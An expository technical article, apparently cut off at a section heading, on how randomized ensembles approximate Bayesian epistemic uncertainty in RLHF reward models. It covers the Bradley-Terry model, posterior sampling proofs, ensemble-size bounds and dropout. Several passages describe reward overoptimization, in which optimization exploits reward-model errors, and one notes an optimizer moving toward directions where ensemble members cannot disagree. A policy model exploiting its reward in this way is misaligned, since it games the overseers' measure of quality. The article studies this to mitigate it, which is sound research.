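# How well randomized ensembles capture epistemic uncertainty in large reward models

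## What does it mean for a reward model to be uncertain?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which is meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models in place of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. They typically gather hundreds of thousands of people's comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then use it to score the far larger number of responses that a language model produces in training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

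The training comparisons cover only a small fraction of what a language model can write. For other text, the reward is an extrapolation, and the number alone does not show this. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) found that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

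That variation is a nuisance, but it may also be informative. Suppose a developer trains several reward models, deliberately adding some randomness to their data, loss or built-in prior assumptions. Together the models form an ensemble, and each model is a member. Where the members' outputs differ a lot, the training data presumably did not determine the right output. In a simple linear model, the right kind of randomness makes this disagreement exactly match the uncertainty prescribed by Bayesian statistics. In a network with billions of weights, the match is approximate, and experiments are needed to show how close it is.

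### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, the backbone, to which developers add a small output network, the head, that turns the backbone's representation of the text into a number. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that a person preferred and the response $y^-$ that the person rejected. To connect rewards with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

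$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the $n$ comparisons:

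$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the preferred response leads by 1, its comparison adds 0.31 to the sum, and the training step widens the gap. If it trails by 1, the comparison adds 1.31, and the step reverses the gap. The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so a single score, such as a reward of 7, has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

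### Optimizing against the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample $n$ responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest reward. The other common way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself (the "policy") so that it produces high-reward responses more often. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty proportional to its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

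$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over responses from the new policy. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

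*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to the objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The exponential magnifies errors in the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is half a point too high becomes $e^5$, or about 150, times more likely than it should be relative to a correctly scored response. Optimization therefore favors responses that the reward model overrates, rather than sampling the model's errors at random.

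When this goes too far, it leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Under best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, where the whole gain has been lost.

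More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gold reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40 percent over that five-hundredfold increase in data. Buying labels indiscriminately is therefore a poor remedy, and it would help to know which rewards the existing labels already support.

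### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An ensemble's average predicted probability can be 0.5 for two very different comparisons. The first is between two birthday greetings, one warm and one witty. The training data contain many similar cases, people split evenly on them, and every member outputs 0.5. The second is between two proofs in a field where the labellers judged very few comparisons. Half of the members output 0.9 and the other half output 0.1.

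The first comparison shows aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the labels themselves. Another thousand labels would only confirm the split. The second shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and which more data or a better model could reduce. The average of 0.5 hides the distinction completely. A standard identity recovers it. Write $Y$ for the label (1 if the person prefers the first response, 0 otherwise) and $p_\theta$ for the probability that a member with weights $\theta$ assigns to $Y=1$. Then

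$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

| Comparison | Members' probabilities | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two greetings | all 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two proofs | half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The same split works with entropy in place of variance. The training method in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) computes the entropy of each member's prediction, averages it over the members, and discards comparisons whose average exceeds 0.6, treating them as ambiguous in themselves. It would discard the greetings, which average 0.69, and keep the proofs, which average 0.33.

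The identity classifies uncertainty by what the members output, and a member can output 0.5 because it lacks relevant training data. If every member assigned nearly equal rewards to any text unlike its training data, the members would agree on the proofs just as they do on the greetings, and the identity would classify all the variance as aleatoric. The method depends on members that differ where data are missing.

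The other caution is that a variance output by a single network is no substitute for disagreement among several networks. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, makes the usual assumption that each response has one true reward and that all the randomness is in the choice between responses, so any spread in the rewards is epistemic. Some researchers instead treat the reward itself as noisy and train a single network to output a mean and a variance for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both, because a small gap in mean reward with little noise can yield the same choice probability as a large gap with a lot of noise.

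### The posterior, and why nobody computes it

Bayesian statistics has an exact account of epistemic uncertainty. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. Each comparison then reweights the candidates by how well they predicted the label. The result is the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

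Strictly, the posterior is a distribution over weights, but each setting of the weights defines a reward function, so the posterior also induces a distribution over reward functions. To predict a new preference, we average $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y'))$ over the posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model as a special case of this average that uses only one setting of the weights.

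Evaluating the product for one setting of the weights is easy. Turning it into probabilities requires an integral over every possible setting, with as many dimensions as there are weights, and the integral has no closed form because of the sigmoid terms. The Laplace approximation, a classic shortcut, replaces the posterior with a bell curve around its peak. Its shape comes from the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For a billion weights that is $10^{18}$ entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each. People who use the shortcut on language models therefore apply it to a small part of the network. A linear head that reads a 2,048-number embedding needs only about four million entries, but the posterior then includes uncertainty only in the head's weights, with all the weights beneath it held fixed.

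An ensemble replaces the integral with an average over $K$ members, as though each were a random draw from the posterior. Whether the members resemble such draws depends on how they are randomized. Even with perfect draws, a single measurement of disagreement from a small ensemble would be imprecise. Reward model ensembles tend to have between three and ten members, and Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance estimated from five draws from a normal distribution has a typical relative error of 71 percent. With ten draws, the error is still 47 percent.

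### The additive constant

Measuring disagreement by the variance of rewards across ensemble members can also be misleading. Suppose one member scores two responses to a prompt 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both gaps equal 1, so both members predict a preference of 0.73 for the first response, and they agree on everything the training data could have taught them. Yet the rewards for the first response, 2 and 12, have a sample variance of 50.

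This happens because the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards for the same prompt. Adding any constant $C(x)$ to all of a prompt's rewards leaves those gaps unchanged, so the loss is the same whatever the constant, and members settle on different ones by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median across members meaningless. In the example, the first member gives the minimum for every response, so taking the minimum is the same as using that member alone. Confidence bounds have a similar problem. If each response's bounds are its average reward plus or minus one standard deviation, they allow preference probabilities from practically 0 to practically 1, although both members output 0.73.

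Real reward models show the effect clearly. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten heads on one frozen backbone, Google's Gemma 2B, and scored the pairs in RewardBench, a public test set in which each prompt comes with an accepted and a rejected response. They computed the variance across the ten heads twice, once for the reward of the accepted response and once for the gap between the two rewards:

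| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the raw reward | Mean variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads erred independently on the two responses, the variance of the gap between the rewards should be about twice that of a single reward. On the reasoning prompts it is about a fiftieth as large as a single reward's, so nearly all of the raw variance there came from an offset shared by both responses. The order of the categories also changes. Chat has the lowest raw variance but the highest gap variance, so allocating a labelling budget by raw variance would have given chat prompts the lowest priority.

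One repair acts during training. *RewardUQ*, following Eisenstein and colleagues, adds to each member's loss a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in a pair:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \big(r_\theta(x,y^+) + r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)^2.$$

The cross-entropy loss does not depend on the constant, so even a weak penalty is enough to determine it. Both members in the example could score the two responses 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps their gap of 1 and reduces the variance between members to zero. The coefficient $\gamma$ has to stay small, because a prompt may have one pair of good responses and one pair of bad ones, and the penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. The penalty also applies only to training prompts, so the members' constants may differ again on unfamiliar ones.

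The other repair is to leave the rewards unadjusted and measure disagreement on a quantity the constant does not affect, either the gap between two rewards or the preference probability. Disagreement can be large on the first measure and small on the second. Members with gaps of 6 and 10 differ by 4 points of reward, but their probabilities are 0.998 and 0.99995, a negligible difference for predicting a choice. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) makes a related point about networks that output a distribution for each reward. Even if a response's distribution is wide, the preference can be clear when the competing response's distribution is far away, so the overlap between the two is more informative than the width of either.

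### Two uses for disagreement

The first use of an uncertainty estimate is to make optimization more cautious. When best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimizes against an ensemble, it can use the lowest member's reward, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, so that responses on which members disagree score lower. In a toy simulation with three possible responses, Banerjee and colleagues found that a policy optimized on noisy rewards had a 39 percent chance of ending up worse than where it started, and that taking the variances into account cut this to 0.15 percent. The simulation drew its noise from known distributions, whereas a developer with a reward model can only estimate the variance.

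The second use is to ask for labels where ensemble members disagree, since human labels should be most informative there. Singhal and colleagues sample twenty responses to each prompt and check which one each member ranks highest. They send the prompt to a human labeller if the top choices differ, and use the ensemble's label if they agree.

One of these uses steers away from uncertain responses and the other towards them, and either direction can be derived mathematically. For Gaussian uncertainty with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hahami and colleagues derive an adjusted reward of $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$ if they assume an adversary and $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ if they average over the possibilities. The uses also place different requirements on the ensemble. Its disagreement only has to put comparisons in roughly the right order to be useful for choosing which ones to label. A penalty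 also requires the size of the disagreement to be about right, or calibrated, on the very responses that optimization selects for their high reward.

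## How do random data, random priors and perturbed losses imitate a Bayesian posterior?

An ensemble avoids computing the posterior's integral because each member needs only one good setting of the weights, which ordinary training can find. The hard part is randomizing each member's training so that the solutions vary as draws from the posterior would.

### Exact samples in linear regression

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a recipe that is exact for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Let $\theta$ be a vector of weights with the prior $N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$, so that each weight has variance $\lambda$ before any data arrive. Each observation is $y_i = \theta^\top x_i + \epsilon_i$, where the noise $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the inputs into a matrix $X$ and the outputs into a vector $y$. The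 posterior is then Gaussian, with

$$\text{covariance } A^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean } A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\bar\theta\Big), \qquad \text{where } A = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I.$$

Lemma 3 of the paper gives a way to sample from this posterior without using the formula. For each member, draw a noisy copy of every target, $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i, \sigma^2)$, and one weight vector from the prior, $\tilde\theta \sim N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$. Then solve

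$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - \theta^\top x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2.$$

The first term is the usual squared error with noisy targets. The second is a regularization penalty that pulls the weights towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, as it normally would. According to the lemma, the solution is an exact sample from the posterior.

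The proof matches moments. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$\theta^* = A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top \tilde y + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\Big).$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean equals the posterior mean, because $\tilde y$ averages to $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ averages to $\bar\theta$. Its covariance is

$$A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^4}X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X + \tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}\,\lambda I\Big)A^{-1} = A^{-1}A\,A^{-1} = A^{-1}.$$

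A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so the two distributions are the same. In the middle factor, the noisy targets supply the part of $A$ that comes from the data, and the prior draw supplies the rest. The recipe needs both kinds of randomness because the members scatter too little if either is missing.

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, give the same algebra for any Gaussian prior. They note that the idea was already known and cite Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

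### A case small enough to solve by hand

Take a single weight with prior $N(0,1)$, noise of variance 1, and one observation, $y=1$ at $x=1$. Each member minimizes $(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\theta - \tilde\theta)^2$, and the solution is the average of its noisy target and its prior draw:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\tilde y + \tilde\theta}{2}.$$

The noisy targets have mean 1 and the prior draws have mean 0, so the members have mean 0.5. Both have variance 1, so the members have variance $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$. The exact posterior also has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5.

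We can add a second feature that also has a $N(0,1)$ prior on its weight but is zero in the only observation. In a reward model, it could be the presence of a legal citation when no labelled response has one. The data contain no information about this weight, so its true posterior variance is still 1. The squared error does not depend on the weight, so the penalty alone determines its value in each member. With random prior draws, that value differs between members. Without them, every member sets the weight to 0, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about a feature it has no data on.

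The table gives the variance across members for each weight, and for the prediction on a new input that has both features.

| Source of randomness | First weight | Second weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy targets only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prior draws only | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Noisy targets and prior draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

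The first row is zero because this training problem has only one solution, which every member reaches wherever it starts. Neural networks have many solutions, so random starting points produce some variety among ensemble members.

As data accumulate, the noisy targets account for a larger share of the ensemble's variance and the prior draws for a smaller one. With $n$ observations at $x=1$, the variance of the first weight is $1/(n+1)$, of which the noisy targets contribute $n/(n+1)^2$ and the prior draws $1/(n+1)^2$. At 99 observations, the targets account for 99 percent of the variance. A developer who checks an ensemble only on familiar text could therefore leave out the random priors and see almost no difference.

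### From noisy targets to reweighted comparisons

Preference labels do not fit this recipe directly. A label records which of two responses won, and adding Gaussian noise to it would turn one win into something like 1.3 wins. Ensembles of reward models randomize the importance of each comparison instead. Suppose the reward is linear in some features of the text, and let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Member $k$ then minimizes a perturbed version of the cross-entropy loss:

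$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_{ik}\,\big[-\log\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big] + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta_k\|^2.$$

The random weights $w_{ik}$ usually come from one of three schemes:

- **Resampling.** The ordinary bootstrap draws $n$ comparisons with replacement, and $w_{ik}$ counts how often comparison $i$ came up.
- **Double or nothing.** Each comparison gets a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability. Osband and colleagues use the equivalent rule of including each data point in a member's training set with probability one half.
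- **Exponential weights.** Each weight comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so every comparison keeps some influence.

All three have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 (very nearly 1 for resampling). The variance sets how far the ensemble members scatter.

*New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) showed that exponential weights reproduce the Bayesian posterior exactly in one simple case, repeated yes-or-no outcomes with a single unknown probability. Suppose people compare the same two responses ten times and the first wins seven times. With no prior penalty, each ensemble member's estimate of the win probability is the total weight of the seven wins divided by the total weight of all ten comparisons. With exponential weights, this ratio follows a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which is also the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior on the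 gap between the two rewards.

The other schemes are rougher approximations with so little data. With double-or-nothing weights, one member in eight gives all three losses zero weight. That member has only wins to fit, so without a penalty its reward gap grows without limit. Ordinary resampling causes the same problem in about 3 percent of members.

With many features, the match to the posterior is no longer exact, but there is a large-sample guarantee. Newton and Raftery introduced exponential weighting to approximate the posterior in 1994, as the weighted likelihood bootstrap, and rescaled the weights to add up to $n$. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, explain that the method doesn't include a prior, but its distribution approaches the posterior as the data grow, provided that the model is correct. *Random weighting in LASSO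 regression* (2020) identifies the limit as the Gaussian distribution in the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the standard result on how posteriors behave with plentiful data.

The reason resembles the proof of Lemma 3. Let $J$ be the average curvature of the loss at its minimum, and let $I$ be the average of $g g^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one data point. Random weights with variance 1 jostle the solution in proportion to those gradients, and Lyddon and colleagues show that the members' covariance tends to

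$$\frac{1}{n}\,J^{-1} I\, J^{-1}.$$

If the model is correct, $I$ equals $J$ and the expression simplifies to $J^{-1}/n$, the covariance of the posterior. If the model is wrong, the two covariances differ. Suppose an analyst estimates an average and assumes the noise has variance 1 when the real variance is 4. The Bayesian posterior has variance $1/n$ because it uses the assumed variance, while the reweighted members have variance $4/n$ because their scatter comes from the data. This departure from the Bayesian answer may be an advantage for a reward model, since its Bradley-Terry assumption is at best approximately true. Lyddon and colleagues cite a result by Müller that the wider distribution can lead to better decisions when the model is wrong.

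The guarantee assumes a fixed number of weights and unlimited data. A network with more weights than training comparisons is far from those conditions, and no comparable theorem covers the method for such networks.

### Patterns without exceptions

Reweighting can only change the relative importance of comparisons already in the data. Suppose that in ten comparisons the two responses differ only in length, and the longer one wins every time. Every resample then consists of ten wins for the longer response. Ten wins are decent evidence that people prefer longer responses, but a preference of 80 percent would also produce ten straight wins about one time in nine. Resampling creates no disagreement between ensemble members to reflect this uncertainty about the strength of the preference.

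In a small example where the reward for length has a $N(0,1)$ prior, the exact posterior for the reward gap between a longer and a shorter response has a standard deviation of about 0.66. Ensemble members trained on resampled data with an ordinary penalty towards zero all arrive at the same gap, 1.63, so their standard deviation is 0. Penalizing each member towards its own random prior draw instead raises the standard deviation to about 0.44, and also using exponential weights raises it to about 0.5. The random prior restores most of the missing uncertainty, but not all of it, because the logistic loss breaks the exact match that held for squared error.

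Osband and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a small neural network. Their training set has eleven points evenly spaced from $-1$ to 1, with a target of 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the others. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting points fits the data and shows almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble becomes uncertain to the right of the data, because some resamples leave out the rightmost point. It remains almost certain to the left, however far the input moves from the data, because every resample has only zeros there.

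The consequences are worse when the ensemble also decides which data to collect. Vaswani and colleagues consider a choice between an option that always gives a reward of 0.25 and one that gives a reward of 1 half the time. The learner does not know the second option's average reward. If it tries that option $m$ times and gets nothing, resampling yields almost all zeros, even after the learner adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data. The probability of trying the better option again falls below $e^{-m\log(m)/20}$. This shrinks faster than the probability of the unlucky run, $2^{-m}$, so rare bad starts account for most of the average total loss, which grows almost in proportion to time.

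Adding an ordinary prior term to the weighted likelihood bootstrap does not solve this problem. *Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* (2021) adds the log prior to each member's objective with a fixed coefficient. *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* (2018) makes that coefficient random. In both methods, a Gaussian prior centred on zero pulls every member's weights towards zero. A random coefficient changes only the strength of that pull, so if a feature is absent from the data, every member still sets its weight to 0. The members differ on that weight only if the centre of the penalty is random.

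### Random weights or random functions

Lemma 3 has a second version, which leads to the method Osband and colleagues recommend. The first version pulls the trained weights towards a random draw $\tilde\theta$. The second freezes $\tilde\theta$, treats it as a complete model $f_{\tilde\theta}$, and trains another model $f_\theta$ to make up the difference between its outputs and the noisy targets:

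$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta} + f_\theta)(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

For linear models this is the same problem under a change of variables, since adding two linear functions is the same as adding their weights. For neural networks it is a different method. The frozen network is called a randomized prior function. Algorithm 1 of the paper trains each member $k$ in four steps:

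1. Give a trainable network $f_\theta$ random starting weights.
2. Make a randomized copy of the data, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling.
3. Draw a prior function $p_k$, for example a network with random weights that training never changes.
4. Train $\theta$ by gradient descent so that the sum $f_\theta + p_k$ fits the randomized data.

Each member's prediction is always the sum of $f_\theta$ and $p_k$. On the training data, $f_\theta$ learns to correct the errors in $p_k$, so the members roughly agree. Far from the data, $f_\theta$ has not been trained to correct $p_k$, so each member's prediction keeps some of its own random function.

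Osband and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring random functions to random weights. First, a network has a huge number of weights and usually only a few outputs, and a belief about plausible outputs is easier to impose on the outputs directly. Second, starting weights strongly affect how well gradient descent works and how the network generalizes. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values uses the same random numbers as both the prior and the starting point, while a separate prior function lets the developer choose the two independently.

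One experiment compared an ensemble with prior functions to an ensemble pulled towards random weights, on a task in which only one of $2^N$ sequences of left and right moves led to a worthwhile reward. Each ensemble had 20 networks. Only the one with prior functions kept solving the task as $N$ grew towards 60, and tuning the strength of the pull helped the other little or not at all. The result clearly favours prior functions, but the networks had only 20 hidden units, and the explanation in terms of outputs and starting points remains a hypothesis.

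How well the method carries over to reward models depends partly on the scale of the prior functions, which the developer has to choose. In a pole-balancing task, small prior functions had too little effect and the agent learned to stay still, while training took longer to override large ones. The prior function must also depend on the response, because a random function of the prompt alone cancels when comparing the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

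Third, Algorithm 1 has no separate penalty on the trained weights, so it is not exact even in the linear case. In the one-observation example, a member that starts from $\theta = 0$ and trains until it converges will fit its noisy target perfectly. Across members, the first weight then has mean 1 and variance 1, whereas the posterior mean and variance are both 0.5. The second weight is still correct, because its gradient is zero and training leaves the prior draw unchanged. With 99 observations, the variance of the first weight is 1/99 instead of 1/100. The error is therefore serious only when data are scarce, which is also when a developer most needs the estimate.

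### How many members are enough?

Lemma 3 establishes that each member is a correct draw, but not how many draws to take. Most of the theory on this question concerns bandits, a simple model of learning by trial and error. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a linear function of $d$ features of the action.

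The standard method, Thompson sampling, draws one set of weights from the posterior in each round and takes the best action under those weights. Ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy introduced, replaces the posterior draw with a randomly chosen ensemble member. The members' past choices then determine the data on which they train, but Lu and Van Roy's version of the lemma covers only actions fixed in advance. A reward model trained once on an existing set of comparisons meets this condition, but one that selects its own comparisons does not.

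Lu and Van Roy nevertheless claimed that the number of members needs to grow only with the logarithm of $T$. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), including Lu and Van Roy, explained why the proof fails. It adds up the losses Thompson sampling would incur at each step of the ensemble's history and treats the sum as the regret of Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling would have produced a different history. The 2022 proof is sound, but it needs a number of members that grows in proportion to $T$, which is hardly practical.

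*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) obtained the first useful bound, with about $d \log T$ members. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) kept that number and lowered the regret to the level of Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduced the number of members by redrawing the random perturbations whenever the data had changed substantially. The table omits constants, and its regret column also omits logarithmic factors. $K$ is the number of available actions.

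| Source | Year | Sufficient number of members | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy | 2017 | $K \log (KT)$ | proof flawed |
| Qin and colleagues | 2022 | $KT/d$ | $\sqrt{dT}$, averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues | 2023 | $d \log T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Janz and colleagues | 2026 | $d \log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hwang and Oh | 2026 | $d\log d + d\log\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

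The number of members cannot fall far below $d$. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári prove that with $d/2$ members or fewer, there are problems on which ensemble sampling has at least a 50% chance of losing a quarter of a point per round forever. Their example allows any action in the unit ball, so each member's best action points in the same direction as its weight vector. The learner therefore only tries actions in the space spanned by its members' initial random draws. If much of the true weight vector lies outside that space, the learner never discovers that part.

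Reward model ensembles are much smaller than this. With ten linear heads on a 2,048-dimensional embedding, the weight vectors can differ along at most nine independent directions. All ten heads agree exactly in the remaining 2,039 directions, whatever the true uncertainty. A response chosen without reference to the ensemble is unlikely to lie entirely in those directions, so its measured variance is noisy but not systematically too low. But an optimizer that searches for responses with high reward and low disagreement can move towards those directions.

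The $d \log T$ result concerns regret and doesn't establish how many members are needed for accurate uncertainty. Low regret requires only enough optimistic members to keep the learner trying promising actions. In the 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues, one member in ten is sufficient, and the algorithm ensures this by multiplying its random perturbations by 40 times a confidence radius. The resulting ensemble makes good decisions in the long run, but its spread is deliberately much wider than the posterior's.

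There is also less theory for models beyond linear ones. Among the earlier bounds that Hwang and Oh survey, one by Sun, Wang and Xu covers generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, and requires about $K \log T$ ensemble members. Qin and colleagues' result extends to Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model, and they point out that training a very wide neural network by gradient descent approximates one. They leave the formal proof to future work, and Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári list more complex models as an open direction.

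### Why not use dropout?

Training many members takes a lot of compute, and dropout could provide the same kind of information from a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, originally to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running the network several times on the same input, and treating the variation in its outputs as an approximate posterior.

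Osband and colleagues object that this variation need not shrink as evidence accumulates. Their Lemma 1 considers a network trained with a fixed dropout rate on the average loss over the data. Duplicating every data point doesn't change the average, so training reaches the same weights. Because the dropout rate is also unchanged, the supposed posterior is the same after a thousand copies of the data as after one. In the regression example above, the true posterior variance would fall from 0.5 to about 0.001.

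A simple case gives the exact relationship. Let a linear network with $d$ units estimate the average of some quantity, and let dropout keep each unit with probability $p$. If the network's mean output is $\mu$, the standard deviation of its output is

$$|\mu|\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With 100 units and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is always a tenth of the estimate, whether the estimate is based on ten labels or ten million. An estimate of zero would therefore have a standard deviation of zero, implying complete certainty.

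Osband and colleagues call their Lemma 1 "somewhat contrived". Real data sets do not grow by exact duplication, and new examples change the trained weights, which can change the variation in the outputs. The lemma also holds the dropout rate and regularization strength fixed, while a developer could adjust both as data accumulate. A later method, concrete dropout, learns the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but note that it does not guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. In their experiment with a small nonlinear network, dropout's uncertainty did not vanish as they added data, which supports the practical concern. A bootstrapped ensemble's uncertainty behaved much more sensibly.

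The duplication argument also applies to ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting points, since they train on an average that duplicates do not change. Osband and colleagues rate them as poorly as dropout on this criterion. Such ensembles can still be useful. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017) reports that an earlier "bootstrapped" game-playing agent did best when its heads differed only in their starting points, with no resampling. Reweighting passes the duplication test because each copy of a data point gets its own independent random weight, and these weights average out more closely as the number of copies grows.

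## What makes the members of a reward model ensemble differ?

The exact methods for linear models give every weight its own random draw. A reward model inherits nearly all of its weights from a pretrained language model, and retraining all of them for each member takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore choose how much of the network the members will share. Sharing more reduces the compute needed but leaves fewer weights that can differ between members.

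The table compares five ways to produce ten rewards for each response. The backbone has 7 billion weights and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The LoRA adapters have rank 8 and modify two matrices in each of 32 layers. The epinet, a small added network, has a random input of ten numbers and two hidden layers of 50 units.

| Construction | What is random | What the members share | Total weights | Backbone passes per response |
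|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | All starting weights, order of all data | Only the data | 70 billion | 10 |
| Separate fine-tuning | Head's starting weights, order of comparisons | The backbone's starting weights | 70 billion | 10 |
| LoRA adapters | Starting weights of adapters and heads, order of comparisons | The backbone | 7.04 billion | 10 |
| Linear heads | Heads' starting weights | The backbone | 7.00004 billion | 1 |
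| Epinet | Epistemic index, fixed prior network | The backbone and the epinet | 7.0004 billion | 1 |

Developers can add bootstrapping or prior functions to any of these.

### Separate backbones

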